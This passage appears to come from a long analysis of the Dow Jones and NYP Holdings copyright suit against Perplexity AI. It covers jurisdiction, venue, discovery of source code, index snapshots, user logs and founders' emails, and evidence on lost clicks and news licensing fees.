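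Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* interprets Failla's ruling as finding it likely that at least some recipients of allegedly infringing answers were in New York. Perplexity had 15 million monthly users by October 2024, so many New Yorkers must have asked it about the news. It is less certain that any of them received an infringing answer, and nothing Failla cited shows that one did. Perplexity's user-activity logs might show this. Moreno (2026) reported in April 2026 that a Manhattan judge had ordered the company to hand over seven more months of them.

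The trademark count needed little further argument because the false attributions allegedly appeared on the same website, which the New York staff supported and the advertisements promoted.

### Where the publishers were injured

Failla also considered a second basis for jurisdiction, which covers wrongs committed outside New York that cause injury inside it. Perplexity said it kept its servers in northern Virginia and its source code in San Francisco, so she treated the alleged wrong as having happened outside New York. The harder question was where a publisher is injured when someone copies its work online.

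In *Penguin v. American Buddha* (2011), New York's highest court considered where a copyright owner is injured when its work is copied online. A website had posted four books for anyone to download free. The court placed the injury in New York, where the copyright owner was, even though there was no evidence that any New Yorker had downloaded the books. The Second Circuit distinguished that case in *Troma v. Centennial Pictures* (2013), in which an agent had licensed films to a German company by pretending to own the rights. The loss there was easy to locate because it consisted of two possible German licensing deals. Judges have since confined *Penguin* to digital piracy.

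Failla thought Perplexity's case was closer to *Penguin*. The publishers say that Perplexity's answers make copies of their articles available to anyone, and that they lose subscribers, advertising and licence fees as a result. The comparison is imperfect, since American Buddha posted entire books for download while Perplexity generates answers to users' questions. But Failla had already found jurisdiction by the first route, so the result does not depend on the comparison. She also did not find that the publishers had lost any subscribers. She wrote that "Defendant's actions harm" the publishers' rights as copyright owners, but she cited the complaint for this.

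Under the Constitution, it must also be fair to make a company defend itself in the state. Perplexity called itself "an early-stage startup with limited resources for cross-country litigation". The publishers answered that Perplexity had recently raised $500 million and was valued at $9 billion. Failla did not think the burden of litigating in New York was enough to defeat jurisdiction.

### Why the case did not move to California

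Venue, the choice of federal district, followed almost automatically from personal jurisdiction, because for these claims a company counts as residing in any district where the court has personal jurisdiction over it.

A judge may still transfer a properly filed case to another district for convenience and in the interests of justice. Both sides accepted that the publishers could have sued in the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco. Failla treated the two courts' familiarity with the law as neutral, because any federal judge can apply federal statutes. But the location may still matter, because she has to follow the Second Circuit, including its *Comline* ruling on abstracts of business news, whereas a judge in San Francisco would follow the Ninth Circuit and could treat *Comline* as persuasive but not binding.

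Most of the other factors, taken together, favored neither court. Each side had important witnesses near home and would find its own coast more convenient. The documents are electronic, and both sides can afford to litigate in either place. The publishers' statistics showed that the Manhattan court had received fewer civil cases per judge than the California court, and finished them faster, in each of the previous six years, but Failla gave the figures little weight.

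Only two factors were not neutral. The location of the main events slightly favoured California. In infringement cases, that location is usually where the defendant designed and developed the product, but for trademark claims judges also consider where the defendant sells it, and Perplexity sells nationwide. The publishers' choice of court favoured New York. A plaintiff's choice gets considerable weight, especially when the plaintiff sues at home, and a defendant has to show that the balance of factors is strongly in its own favour, so one factor slightly favouring California was unlikely to be enough.

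The *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* later sued Perplexity in the same Manhattan court, but Failla declined to treat their suits as related to this one, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported. The suits went to Judges Vernon Broderick and Loretta Preska, so three judges in the same court could reach different conclusions about the same product.

### The forum clause in Perplexity's terms of service

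Perplexity also based its case for California on Section 10.7 of its terms of service, a forum-selection clause that commits users to bring certain disputes in a particular court. Day wrote in his letter that by accepting the terms, the publishers had agreed to litigate intellectual property disputes in San Francisco. Perplexity later argued in its motion that the terms applied because the publishers had used the product to generate the examples in their complaint. This argument could have been powerful because, under the Supreme Court's *Atlantic Marine* decision, a valid forum-selection clause normally outweighs the plaintiff's choice of court.

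Failla gave two reasons for rejecting it. The more conventional was that Perplexity had not sufficiently alleged any of the three things it needed to show: that it had reasonably communicated the clause to the publishers, that the clause was mandatory, and that the clause covered these parties and claims.

Her other reason was that the publishers were not "users" in the general sense, because they had accepted the terms only to investigate possible infringement. There is a good practical case for this, since a publisher cannot see what an answer engine does with its articles without asking it questions, and enforcing the clause would let the company under investigation choose the court. The reasoning is less obvious under contract law, because an unusual motive for entering an agreement does not usually release someone from it. Failla cited a Second Circuit decision that lets a plaintiff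 resist such a clause where enforcing it would be unreasonable or unjust, but she did not develop the point. She also did not consider whether the clause binds Perplexity's ordinary customers.

### The ten works registered after the first complaint

The publishers' first complaint covered 326 works, all of them already registered. In December 2024 the publishers added ten more that had been registered since the suit began, bringing the total to 336. The number of works affects how much the publishers could win.

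Perplexity argued that the ten came too late because the Copyright Act, as applied in *Fourth Estate*, requires registration before a lawsuit. It relied on *Malibu Media v. Doe* (2019), in which another Manhattan judge refused to let a plaintiff fix a premature claim by registering the work and then amending the complaint. Courts in California have ruled the same way, and one reasoned that such amendments would undermine the purpose of *Fourth Estate*.

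Failla distinguished those cases because their plaintiffs had sued over unregistered works from the start and then tried to fix the mistake. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings had left the ten works out of their first complaint and added them only after registration. Federal judges in Illinois, Texas and California have allowed such additions.

The distinction does not fully answer *Doe*. The judge in that case reasoned that the statute also bars a claim that was timely when added but would have been premature when the action began, and the ten works fit that description. Failla was more persuaded by *Neu Productions v. Outside Interactive* (2024), a decision from her own court that rested on practical grounds. If she dismissed the claims over the ten works, the publishers could file a second suit over them and ask to join it to the first. She acknowledged the risk that plaintiffs might sue whenever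 they liked and update their complaints as registrations arrived, which would make the registration requirement a "meaningless formality". That risk was small here, because 326 of the 336 works had been registered on time. Even if an appeals court preferred the reasoning in *Doe*, the publishers would lose about 3 per cent of the works in the case.

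## Evidence from inside Perplexity: source code, logs and emails

Only Perplexity can count how many of the publishers' articles it has copied. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings conceded this by alleging hundreds of thousands "upon information and belief". They can't test that figure with their four screenshots, but they can through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant records. Since the autumn of 2025 the publishers have asked for Perplexity's source code, copies of its index, records of users' questions, internal documents on performance and the founders' emails.

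Most of what Perplexity has handed over is confidential, so the public knows about it mainly from the lawyers' arguments. But those arguments have confirmed a few things the publishers could only guess at in 2024.

### What outsiders can see of the crawling

A website's owner can see which programs visit, but not what they do with the pages afterwards. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells them tools for blocking bots, published its observations of Perplexity in August 2025 in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Corral, Singhal and colleagues reported that Perplexity first visits a site under its own name and, if blocked, appears to disguise itself by changing its user agent (the name a program gives to a website) and the network its requests come from. They also observed it ignoring robots.txt files or failing to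 fetch them.

Perplexity rejected the analysis. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes the company's claim that Cloudflare had mistaken 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a third-party cloud browser service, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, which would be at most 1.5 per cent of that traffic. This is a serious objection to any estimate of volume, but it does less to explain why disguised visits would begin after a site had blocked the declared crawler. By giving the figure, Perplexity also confirmed that it sometimes fetches pages through another company's service, one of the routes the publishers suspected.

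Perplexity also answered that visiting a page in response to a user's question is not crawling. Its *Agents or Bots?*, published in reply to Cloudflare, contrasts older bots, which indexed sites under rules set by the sites' owners, with newer AI assistants. CNN (2026) alleges that two Perplexity programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, build a search index and also supply content "in real time" to the language models. If CNN is right, inspecting the index alone could miss some of the copying, because a page fetched for a single question might never enter it.

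Articles could also reach Perplexity without its software visiting the *Journal* or the *Post*, in which case the publishers' server records would show no trace of Perplexity. The publishers' first complaint allows for this, mentioning copies taken from "third-party search indices". Reddit (2025) sued over such a route, accusing Perplexity and several scraping companies of getting around the measures that protect its data. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a Manhattan judge let most of the case continue on 31 July 2026. According to the article, Reddit alleges that a firm called SerpApi scraped its content to sell to Perplexity.

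The dispute over robots.txt has had more attention than its legal weight deserves. The file is a request that works only if a crawler is programmed to read and obey it, and it doesn't lock anything. Barry Sookman (2025), a lawyer who writes about copyright, reports that on 15 December 2025 Judge Stein ruled in Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt when crawling a site does not violate the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The ruling was the first of its kind in an AI copyright case.

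Dow Jones and NYP Holdings have not made a circumvention claim, so the ruling does not directly weaken their case. Their input claim depends on unlicensed copying, regardless of what was in robots.txt. If Perplexity obeyed the *Journal*'s robots.txt but copied the same story from a licensee's site, it would still have no licence. The file matters more to wilfulness, because a company whose crawler read a refusal and returned under another name would struggle to argue that it thought the owner did not object. Cloudflare's observations suggest that Perplexity did this, but they concern websites in general and include no count of *Journal* or *Post* articles.

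### Source code

Perplexity's source code, the text of its programs, could show what its crawlers do when a site refuses them, whether the system saves whole pages or extracts, how long it keeps them, and how many copies it makes while producing an answer. It could not show which articles Perplexity copied, because saving a page does not change the program's code.

The publishers asked Failla for access to Perplexity's source code on 27 October 2025, in one of two motions described in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Dow Jones moves to compel Perplexity to allow source code inspection* (2025). They said they needed the code to understand how the product works, and that Perplexity might have "curated" any documents describing it to leave out "bad facts".

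In a letter three days later, Perplexity (2025) objected that nobody had accused it of stealing code, and that if wanting to know how software works were reason enough to inspect it, inspection would be justified in any case about software. It offered technical documents instead and asked the publishers to read those first. It also said that its code was not stored in one place and that the parts that read websites were neither separate nor labelled, so engineers would have to search large sections to find them. Perplexity said it could not provide some of what the publishers wanted, because other companies control the code of the language models and of third-party scrapers.

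The objection has some force for the output claim, which the publishers can largely argue by comparing answers with articles. It is weaker for the input claim, where the dispute is about how the system makes and keeps copies. In *UMG v. Escape Media* (2014), one of the older cases cited in the letter, a court barred the defendants from making an argument because they had deliberately destroyed source code that could have contradicted it. Perplexity cited instead *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), in which the judge refused an inspection because other records were enough to explain the program.

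Perplexity's letter also helped the publishers a little. In it, the company accepted their description of it as one that "indexes" the internet, and compared this with what Google has done for decades. In December 2024, its previous lawyer had mentioned an index only as something the publishers alleged. Perplexity also wrote that its technology "passes relevant text" to the language models. Neither statement in the letter shows how much of a *Journal* story the index holds or the models receive.

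On 3 November Failla agreed to hold a telephone conference on 24 November, but told the two sides to negotiate first because the publishers seemed to have filed too early. The two sides then agreed on a set of rules, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulated Source Code Protocol* (2026), filed on 20 January. Failla therefore seems never to have had to decide how relevant the code was. The protocol sets out how an inspection works but not how much code Perplexity must offer, since it applies only "to the extent" that a party makes code available.

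The inspection takes place in the San Francisco office of Perplexity's lawyers, on two computers without network connections. The publishers' lawyers and up to six outside experts may read the code there during office hours. They leave their phones outside and may take notes but not copy code into them. They can ask for printouts, normally up to 500 pages per version of the code and no more than 25 consecutive pages. The reference to versions is useful to the publishers, who had asked for historical as well as current code, because the program that answered their test questions in 2024 may have changed a good deal since.

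The parties must file under seal anything that quotes the code. Nobody may use information from the code in another lawsuit, so CNN, Britannica and the *New York Times* must each seek their own inspection. If the code is damaging, the public may first learn of it from a redacted brief.

### Snapshots of the index

A snapshot is a copy, taken at one moment, of Perplexity's retrieval database, which Perplexity calls a "searchable database" in its fair use defence. It is the most direct evidence for the input claim, because the publishers can check whether it holds the full text of their articles. By the spring of 2026 Perplexity had produced two snapshots in the Dow Jones case, totalling more than 300 terabytes, according to Minerva26's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now* (2026), an analysis by a company that tracks discovery rulings.

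The snapshots could contain everything the publishers suspect or hardly any of it, and it is hard to tell which from their size. A 1,000-word article takes up about 6 kilobytes as plain text, so half a million of them would need only 3 gigabytes, or roughly 0.002 per cent of a 150-terabyte snapshot.

A snapshot also misses whatever Perplexity had already deleted or not yet added. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings describe indexes of this kind as continuously updated. If Perplexity deleted each *Journal* story after two weeks, two snapshots taken a year apart would together contain about a month's worth of stories, although Perplexity had copied more than a year's worth. Under the publishers' theory, the deleted copies infringed too. If Perplexity never deletes anything, a single recent snapshot would contain nearly every story it had copied.

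The source code or technical documents should show how long the system keeps a page. An expert could then use two snapshots to estimate how many articles Perplexity copied in total. Without that figure, finding 20,000 articles would prove that Perplexity copied at least that many, but wouldn't settle whether it copied the "hundreds of thousands" the publishers claim. The snapshots could also explain the half-invented *Post* article, but only if one of them still contains the copy from August 2024.

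### User-activity logs

According to Minerva26, each entry in Perplexity's user-activity logs records a user's question, how the system found and ranked material to answer it, the instructions it sent to the language model, and the answer the user received. The publishers could use these records to trace a single *Journal* story from question to answer. If the instructions include the retrieved passages, as they normally do in retrieval-augmented generation, the log would also show how much of the article the model was given.

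In 2024 the publishers suspected that Perplexity kept an archive of its answers, and the logs are, at least in part, that archive. It is less clear how long Perplexity would ordinarily keep them, because a company that has been sued must preserve relevant records whatever its usual practice.

Perplexity first produced a little over 100 terabytes of logs. When Failla ordered the further seven months in April 2026, Moreno reported, she rejected the argument that producing them would be unduly burdensome and found the burden proportional to the needs of the case. Minerva26 puts one day of logs at about 20 terabytes. At that rate, the first production covered only about five days, unless it was a sample or came from a time when Perplexity had fewer users. Seven months would be more than 4,000 terabytes, around ten times everything Perplexity had produced before.

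The amount matters because verbatim copying may be rare. If an expert drew a million answers at random and found no reproduced article, the true rate would, with 95 per cent confidence, be below about three in a million. Perplexity received 250 million questions a month in mid-2024, so even that rate would allow up to 750 reproduced articles a month. The publishers would be more likely to find these by searching whole months of logs for their own web addresses and sentences, because a random sample can estimate how common copying is but will often miss rare examples.

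The months that the logs cover also matter. Perplexity says that it has guardrails against infringement, and if it strengthened them after the publishers sued, logs from 2026 would understate what users could get in 2024. In the suits against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. The public reports on the Perplexity case do not identify the seven months that Failla chose.

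Even complete logs have nothing to say about an article that Perplexity stored and never retrieved. For those the publishers need the snapshots.

People tell an answer engine about their illnesses, debts and colleagues, and the users in these logs are not parties to the case. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes how Judge Wang dealt with the same tension between openness and privacy, starting with a May 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve data. In the Dow Jones case, a protective order of 1 August 2025 covers confidential material. In a related case brought by Britannica, the court had Perplexity host the extra logs for inspection, probably mainly because of their volume, but this also keeps the data on Perplexity's own systems. Such rules limit who can read the questions but don't make the users anonymous, and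 published accounts of the April order don't mention whether Perplexity must remove names first.

### The publishers' own questions in the logs

Perplexity has also used the logs. In late February 2026 it told Failla that it had searched its database and found hundreds of queries the publishers made before they sued, which it identified by "their timing and substance". *Perplexity claims News Corp tried to ‘entrap’ chatbot to make copyright case* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Perplexity called these queries entrapment and asked for the publishers' full record of them. The publishers had handed over a few and withheld the rest under work-product protection, which covers material that a party prepares for a lawsuit.

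In Perplexity's main example, the user asked about a *Journal* investigation into drug advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and then about the article itself. Perplexity summarised it both times. When the user asked for the first paragraph, it gave another summary. It declined to retype the first two paragraphs word for word. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer said the publishers had at one point pressed "retry" more than 50 times.

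Perplexity's figure of "hundreds" of queries is the first public indication of how many attempts the four screenshots took. It weakens the publishers' position on how often Perplexity reproduces articles, because a reproduced column looks less typical if it took hundreds of questions to get one. But the figure covers all the queries Perplexity attributes to the publishers, including ordinary questions about the news, and the company has not said how many asked for full text or how many of those succeeded. Perplexity still returned the entire Mets column after two requests.

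The refusals also help Perplexity only on verbatim copying. The same exchange contains three summaries of a *Journal* article, and the publishers dispute Perplexity's view that such summaries are lawful. The guardrails are also no defense to the input claim, because a product can refuse to print an article while holding a complete copy of it.

Perplexity argued that the publishers gave up work-product protection when they typed their questions into the product of the company they meant to sue. That seems right for the text of the questions, which Perplexity already has. The publishers have a better case for protecting their internal notes and their list of tests to run, since these would reveal how their lawyers were thinking. Without the list, though, Perplexity can't be sure that it has found all the publishers' queries, or that it hasn't included some from unrelated users. Published reports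 do not say how Failla ruled.

### Britannica's request and the registration dates

Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster are suing Perplexity in the same court over the same technology. Perplexity gave them the snapshots and logs it had already produced for Dow Jones without dispute. On 8 May 2026 they asked for ten more months of data. Minerva26 recounts that Magistrate Judge Cave found all of it relevant but thought ten months disproportionate. She ordered one more snapshot of the index and six more months of logs.

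Both judges used the plaintiffs' copyright registration dates to decide which months counted. Copying an article before it is registered can still infringe, because copyright exists from the moment someone writes the text, but that copying is worth much less to a plaintiff. An owner must register before suing and generally can't claim statutory damages, the fixed sums that US law offers in place of proven losses, for infringement that began before registration.

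A window of dates is workable for retrieval because an answer engine may copy the same article repeatedly, so each month of logs can contain new acts of copying. Copying for training, by contrast, is finished once a model goes on sale. Most of Britannica's and Merriam-Webster's registrations took effect between April and December 2025, so their window starts in that period. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings had registered all but ten of their works before they sued, so under the same rule their window starts earlier. The rule keeps requests to a manageable size, but it can also leave out months in which Perplexity was doing the same thing.

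Perplexity had told Britannica informally that hosting the data would cost $12,000 to $14,000 a month, then put the figure in the hundreds of thousands in its formal declarations. Cave viewed the higher estimate "with considerable skepticism" because nothing in the record explained the change. Minerva26 suspects that the first estimate left out the cost of retrieving the data from deep storage, which would be plausible at 20 terabytes a day, but Perplexity never told the court that. Cave required Britannica to contribute the $6,000 a month it had already offered. By then, two judges had rejected Perplexity's burden argument over the same kind of record.

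### Performance documents and the founders' emails

The publishers were less successful in seeking documents on how Perplexity measures and improves its product's performance. Failla refused the request on 20 March 2026 because further talks between the parties over search terms were unlikely to produce results, according to *Publishers Can't Get Performance Docs From Perplexity* (Weld, 2026). Her reason was practical, and she may still have thought the documents relevant. They might have shown whether Perplexity tested its answers for copied text, or counted it as a success when users did not click through to a source. The publishers may still find some of this information in the logs or emails, but they will have to piece together what an internal report could have set out directly.

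Emails can show what Perplexity's founders knew and intended, which code and logs do not record. The publishers asked about the origin of the "Skip the Links" slogan, Perplexity's reasons for adding citations, and its assessments of what generative AI might do to journalism. An email from 2023 predicting that readers would stop visiting newspapers would be valuable to them, as would any discussion of whether to pay publishers. They have already quoted co-founder Denis Yarats saying in June 2024 that "you have to work together with the content creators".

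The parties first argued over the date range and whose files to search. The publishers wanted documents from 1 January 2022, because the founders' decision to change their business model might be revealing. In a second letter of 30 October 2025, Perplexity (2025) answered that it had not thought of the answer engine until October 2022, and had previously been building a tool to turn ordinary questions into database commands. It offered a start date of 1 August 2022 and agreed to search the files of three of its four founders. It resisted searching those of the fourth, Andy Konwinski, saying that he had held the title of president but had never taken part in daily operations.

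Perplexity's position on the dates seems reasonable, since a database tool copied no newspapers and the August date still covers the two months before the change of plan. The publishers had a fair point about Konwinski, because even a president who did little in the office may have talked to investors about where the content would come from. Perplexity called that speculation. Published accounts don't say how either dispute ended.

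The publishers had more success with personal accounts. In July 2026 Failla ordered access to the Gmail correspondence of Yarats and another co-founder, Johnny Ho. She cited evidence that both men had used personal email for company business and, in the words of MLex's *Dow Jones, NYP Holdings win access to Perplexity AI founders' personal emails* (2026), "their apparent difficulty remembering the fact". She did not find that either had hidden anything, and founders of new companies often use whichever account is open. The emails have not become public. They could be the strongest evidence of wilfulness in the case or have no bearing on it.

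### The schedule and the present position

MLex reported the Gmail ruling on 8 July, only 12 days before fact discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, was due to close. Dow Jones and Perplexity had originally proposed to finish fact discovery by 4 June and expert discovery by 2 September. Failla later extended each deadline by about six and a half weeks, to 20 July and 19 October, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026*. She also set a pretrial conference for 15 September. The experts would use the terabytes of logs and snapshots to work out how many articles were copied.

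Those dates have all passed. By early December 2026, no report of the September conference, further extension or expert's count had become public. The usual next step is summary judgment, in which a judge decides any issue that the evidence leaves in no real dispute. The briefs for it would probably contain the first public figures from the index and the logs, though parts may be blacked out. The *New York Times* and *Chicago Tribune* suits against Perplexity are well behind this one. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *NYT, Chicago Tribune, Perplexity AI submit case management plans* (2026) shows a proposed start of 15 September 2027 for their summary judgment briefs.

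## Evidence of lost readers and licence fees

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings say that Perplexity deprives them of revenue from subscriptions, advertising and licence fees. Their 2024 complaint doesn't give a figure for any of these losses, which is normal at the start of a lawsuit. Each loss needs different evidence.

To estimate lost advertising revenue, the publishers need the number of lost visits and the value of each. That value may be low for the *Journal*. Josh Stinchcomb, Dow Jones's chief revenue officer, said in AdExchanger's *Why News Corp Is Both Suing* that logged-in readers account for the vast majority of reading on its site, and that a big business advertiser might care about reaching only 20,000 particular people. An unknown visitor from a search result is of little use to that advertiser. The *Post* probably depends more on casual visitors, since the publishers mention a paywall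 only for the *Journal*.

A lost subscription is worth far more than a lost visit, but it is harder to prove. The publishers would have to find people who cancelled, or never signed up, because Perplexity's answers were enough for them. Dow Jones knows a good deal about its subscribers and could look for a change in cancellations or ask people why they left. Perplexity would presumably want the subscription records too, because steadily rising subscriptions would weaken the claim. The publishers could answer that subscriptions would have risen faster without Perplexity.

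The best evidence of lost licence fees is contracts and negotiations, which can show what other companies pay for similar uses and whether any of them asked for a lower price because Perplexity was paying nothing.

The only sums of money that Dow Jones and NYP Holdings cite as evidence of their losses are Perplexity's own. They call its fundraising of more than $150 million and its $3 billion valuation "indicative" of a potentially massive transfer of revenue from news publishers. This is weak evidence, because investors were betting on what Perplexity might earn from questions of every kind, and their money did not come from newspaper readers.

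### How often people click

Srinivas has twice answered questions in public about what happens to websites if users read Perplexity's answer and never visit the source, both times by pointing to Perplexity's citations. Neither reply, as the publishers quote it, includes a click-through rate (the share of answers or links that lead to a visit).

The publishers say they detected "virtually no click-through traffic" from Perplexity's source links, although Perplexity was receiving about 250 million queries a month. They are in a position to know, because a website's records usually show where a visitor came from. But they don't give the number of visits. That number should be compared with the number of answers that cited the *Journal* or the *Post*, because the 250 million queries include questions about subjects such as recipes and software.

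If one answer in a thousand did, that would be 250,000 answers a month. Search Engine Land reported that TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for their content, put the click-through rate of AI search engines at 0.74 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. At that rate, those answers would bring 1,850 visits, which two large newspapers could fairly call virtually none. The publishers' statement is therefore quite believable, but it does not show that Perplexity's users clicked less than other AI search users.

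Most of the public measurements since then cover other products. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used records of US households' desktop browsing to count how many ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked what 900 US adults did after Google showed them an AI Overview, a generated answer that appears above the ordinary results. TollBit's later figures appear in Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping*.

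| Source | Product and period | Share leading to a visit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TollBit, in Search Engine Land | AI search engines, October to December 2024 | 0.74 per cent | 8.63 per cent for Google search |
| TollBit, in Digiday | AI tools, October to December 2025 | 0.27 per cent | 0.8 per cent in April to June 2025 |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT, October 2024 to July 2025 | 5.4 per cent of 409,133 sessions | 31.1 per cent of Google queries |
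| Chapekis and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, March 2025 | About 1 per cent of page visits led to a click on a cited source | None for cited sources |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. A ChatGPT session can contain many answers, and some sessions involve no web search. Chapekis and colleagues could match clicks only to the first three sources in each Overview. TollBit has a commercial interest in reporting low click rates, but the academic researchers also found that few people click.

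People report clicking through to sources more often than browsing records show. In a survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 9 per cent of respondents across 27 countries and territories used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the source, which would be nearly half of those users. Some people may remember the stories they opened and forget the rest, so the browsing records deserve more weight.

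Publishers with AI licensing deals are paid, but they still seem to lose clicks. TollBit found that click-through to their sites fell from 8.8 per cent at the start of 2025 to 1.33 per cent at the end. Low click-through is therefore common to written answers in general and does not show that Perplexity copied without permission.

### What those readers would otherwise have done

A low click-through rate does not show how many people would have read the article if Perplexity had not existed. Someone who asks Perplexity about a *Journal* story might otherwise have opened the *Journal*, read another paper's version, asked ChatGPT, or not looked it up at all. The *Journal* loses a reader only in the first case, and if that reader already subscribes, the immediate loss is one page view.

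The number of visits the *Journal* loses to Perplexity depends on how many users would otherwise have searched Google. At TollBit's rates for late 2024, 1,000 Perplexity answers that cite the *Journal* send it about 7 visitors, or 0.74 per cent. If all 1,000 users had instead run a Google search that listed the same story, Google would have sent about 86, so the *Journal* has lost about 79 visits. If only 100 of them would have searched Google and the others would not have visited the *Journal* at all, Google would have sent about 9, and the loss is one or two visits.

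In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen tested Google's AI Overviews in a randomised experiment. According to PPC Land, they studied 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers. Showing an Overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5 per cent. Because chance decided who saw the Overviews, the experiment can show what people would have done without them. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, cites a second randomised experiment with about the same result. Chapekis and colleagues had found a similar gap, with people clicking on 8 per cent of result pages with an Overview and 15 per cent of those without one, but they could not rule out that different questions explained some of it.

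These experiments support the publishers' general claim that a written answer can replace a visit. They are less informative about Perplexity, whose users chose an answer engine and might otherwise have used another one. Google also leaves Overviews off some searches about breaking news, as the Reuters Institute points out, so the experiments may include few of the questions that would lead someone to a new *Journal* story.

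By mid-2026, Overviews appeared on about 40 per cent of US Google searches, according to Liu. Someone who gave up Perplexity for Google would now often get a written answer there too. The publishers therefore probably lost fewer visits to each Perplexity answer in 2026 than in 2024.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Nicolas Padilla and three colleagues of 2,041 people who started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their use of search engines hardly changed for about five months and then fell by 21.7 per cent. Traffic to the 500 largest websites did not fall significantly, while traffic to the smallest sites fell by 41.8 per cent. This fits poorly with the *Post*'s claim of lost readers, since the *Post* says it has one of the most visited news websites in the country. The researchers also found that traffic to display-ad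 servers fell, especially among frequent online shoppers, which fits the advertising claim better.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) is more helpful to the publishers. It estimates that adopting ChatGPT lowered the share of households' browsing that went to both news sites and search engines. However, the households may not have read less news if they spent more time online overall.

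A proven fall in traffic could still have several causes. Google Search sent publishers 34 per cent fewer page views in December 2025 than a year earlier, according to Chartbeat figures in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Publishers' total page views fell by only 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios called normal. An expert for the *Post* would have to separate Perplexity's effect from those of changes at Google, the election calendar and much larger chatbots.

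Perplexity can also cite evidence that publishers gain from appearing in AI answers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) links blocking AI crawlers to a loss of traffic, though the estimate from one of its three datasets is imprecise. On 31 August 2026, Google let every website leave AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search. Liu found that a week later, more than 99.5 per cent of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers still appeared as sources. Liu suggests that a citation brings visibility and some clicks, and that the same reasoning applies to Perplexity.

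But a publisher can be worse off because of AI answers and still want to appear in them. If the *Journal* withdraws, the answer cites another newspaper, and the *Journal* loses the few clicks it was getting without regaining its old readers. Liu measured whether sites leave when they are free to, which doesn't show whether they would prefer a web without Overviews.

The visitors who do click may be unusually valuable. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)* put the subscription rate at 1.34 per cent for visitors from AI tools and 0.55 per cent for visitors from search. Perplexity's visitors ranked second, behind those from Microsoft's own Copilot. The higher rate does not make up for the missing clicks. Combined with TollBit's click-through rates, these figures imply about 99 subscriptions from a million citations in AI search, against 475 from a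 million Google links. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different sites.

Perplexity could produce much better evidence than any of this by leaving the publishers' articles out of the answers it gives to a random half of its users. The parties could then compare how often each half visited the two newspapers. The comparison would also separate the effect of using these articles from the effect of answer engines in general, which matters because Perplexity may lawfully draw readers away with facts it found elsewhere.

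### News Corp's licences with OpenAI and Meta

The licensing claim is easier to price, because News Corp has sold similar permissions to other AI companies.

News Corp announced its agreement with OpenAI in May 2024. Axios' *News Corp. strikes content licensing deal with OpenAI* reports that OpenAI may display News Corp's content in response to users' questions and use it "to enhance its products". The deal covers current and archived articles from the *Journal*, the *Post*, *Barron's*, MarketWatch and several British and Australian newspapers. Engadget's *Meta signs a multimillion dollar AI licensing deal with News Corp* (2026) put the value of the OpenAI deal at around $250 million over five years.

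Showing current articles in answers is close to what the publishers accuse Perplexity of doing without permission. It is less clear whether OpenAI may also train models on the articles, because enhancing a product could include training but the announcement does not mention it.

The scope of the Meta agreement, which became public in March 2026, is clearer. Roush (2026), in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*, cites the *Journal*'s own report that Meta will pay up to $50 million a year for at least three years. Meta may retrieve new information from News Corp's US and British titles to answer users' questions, and may train on other material such as archives. The *Journal* attributed these terms to people familiar with the deal. News Corp confirmed the agreement to Engadget, but not the terms.

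OpenAI's deal comes to roughly $50 million a year, and Meta's to up to $50 million. The publishers cannot simply charge Perplexity the same amount, because the fees cover many titles that are not in this lawsuit, and Meta's also covers training, which the publishers do not accuse Perplexity of. No public source gives the share of either fee that is for retrieval. OpenAI and Meta also have far more users than Perplexity.

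Some publishers get much less, at a tenth of a cent per page, while the large direct deals go mostly to the biggest publishing groups, Rijo (2026) reports in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*. If every one of Perplexity's 250 million monthly questions in 2024 had used one page from the *Journal* or the *Post*, Perplexity would have owed $250,000 a month at that price, or $3 million a year. Perplexity would call this the market rate for fetching a page. The publishers would call it irrelevant to them, because Stinchcomb told AdExchanger that the *Journal* is among a handful of publishers with the leverage to get big upfront payments.

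Content licences now have many buyers and sellers. Tobitt (2026) notes in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that publishers' AI deals commonly cover the use of their content to answer questions, and mentions a usage-based agreement between Amazon and Reach, the owner of the *Mirror*. Southern (2026) compares newer payment schemes from three technology companies in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*.

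### Whether an unpaid fee is a loss

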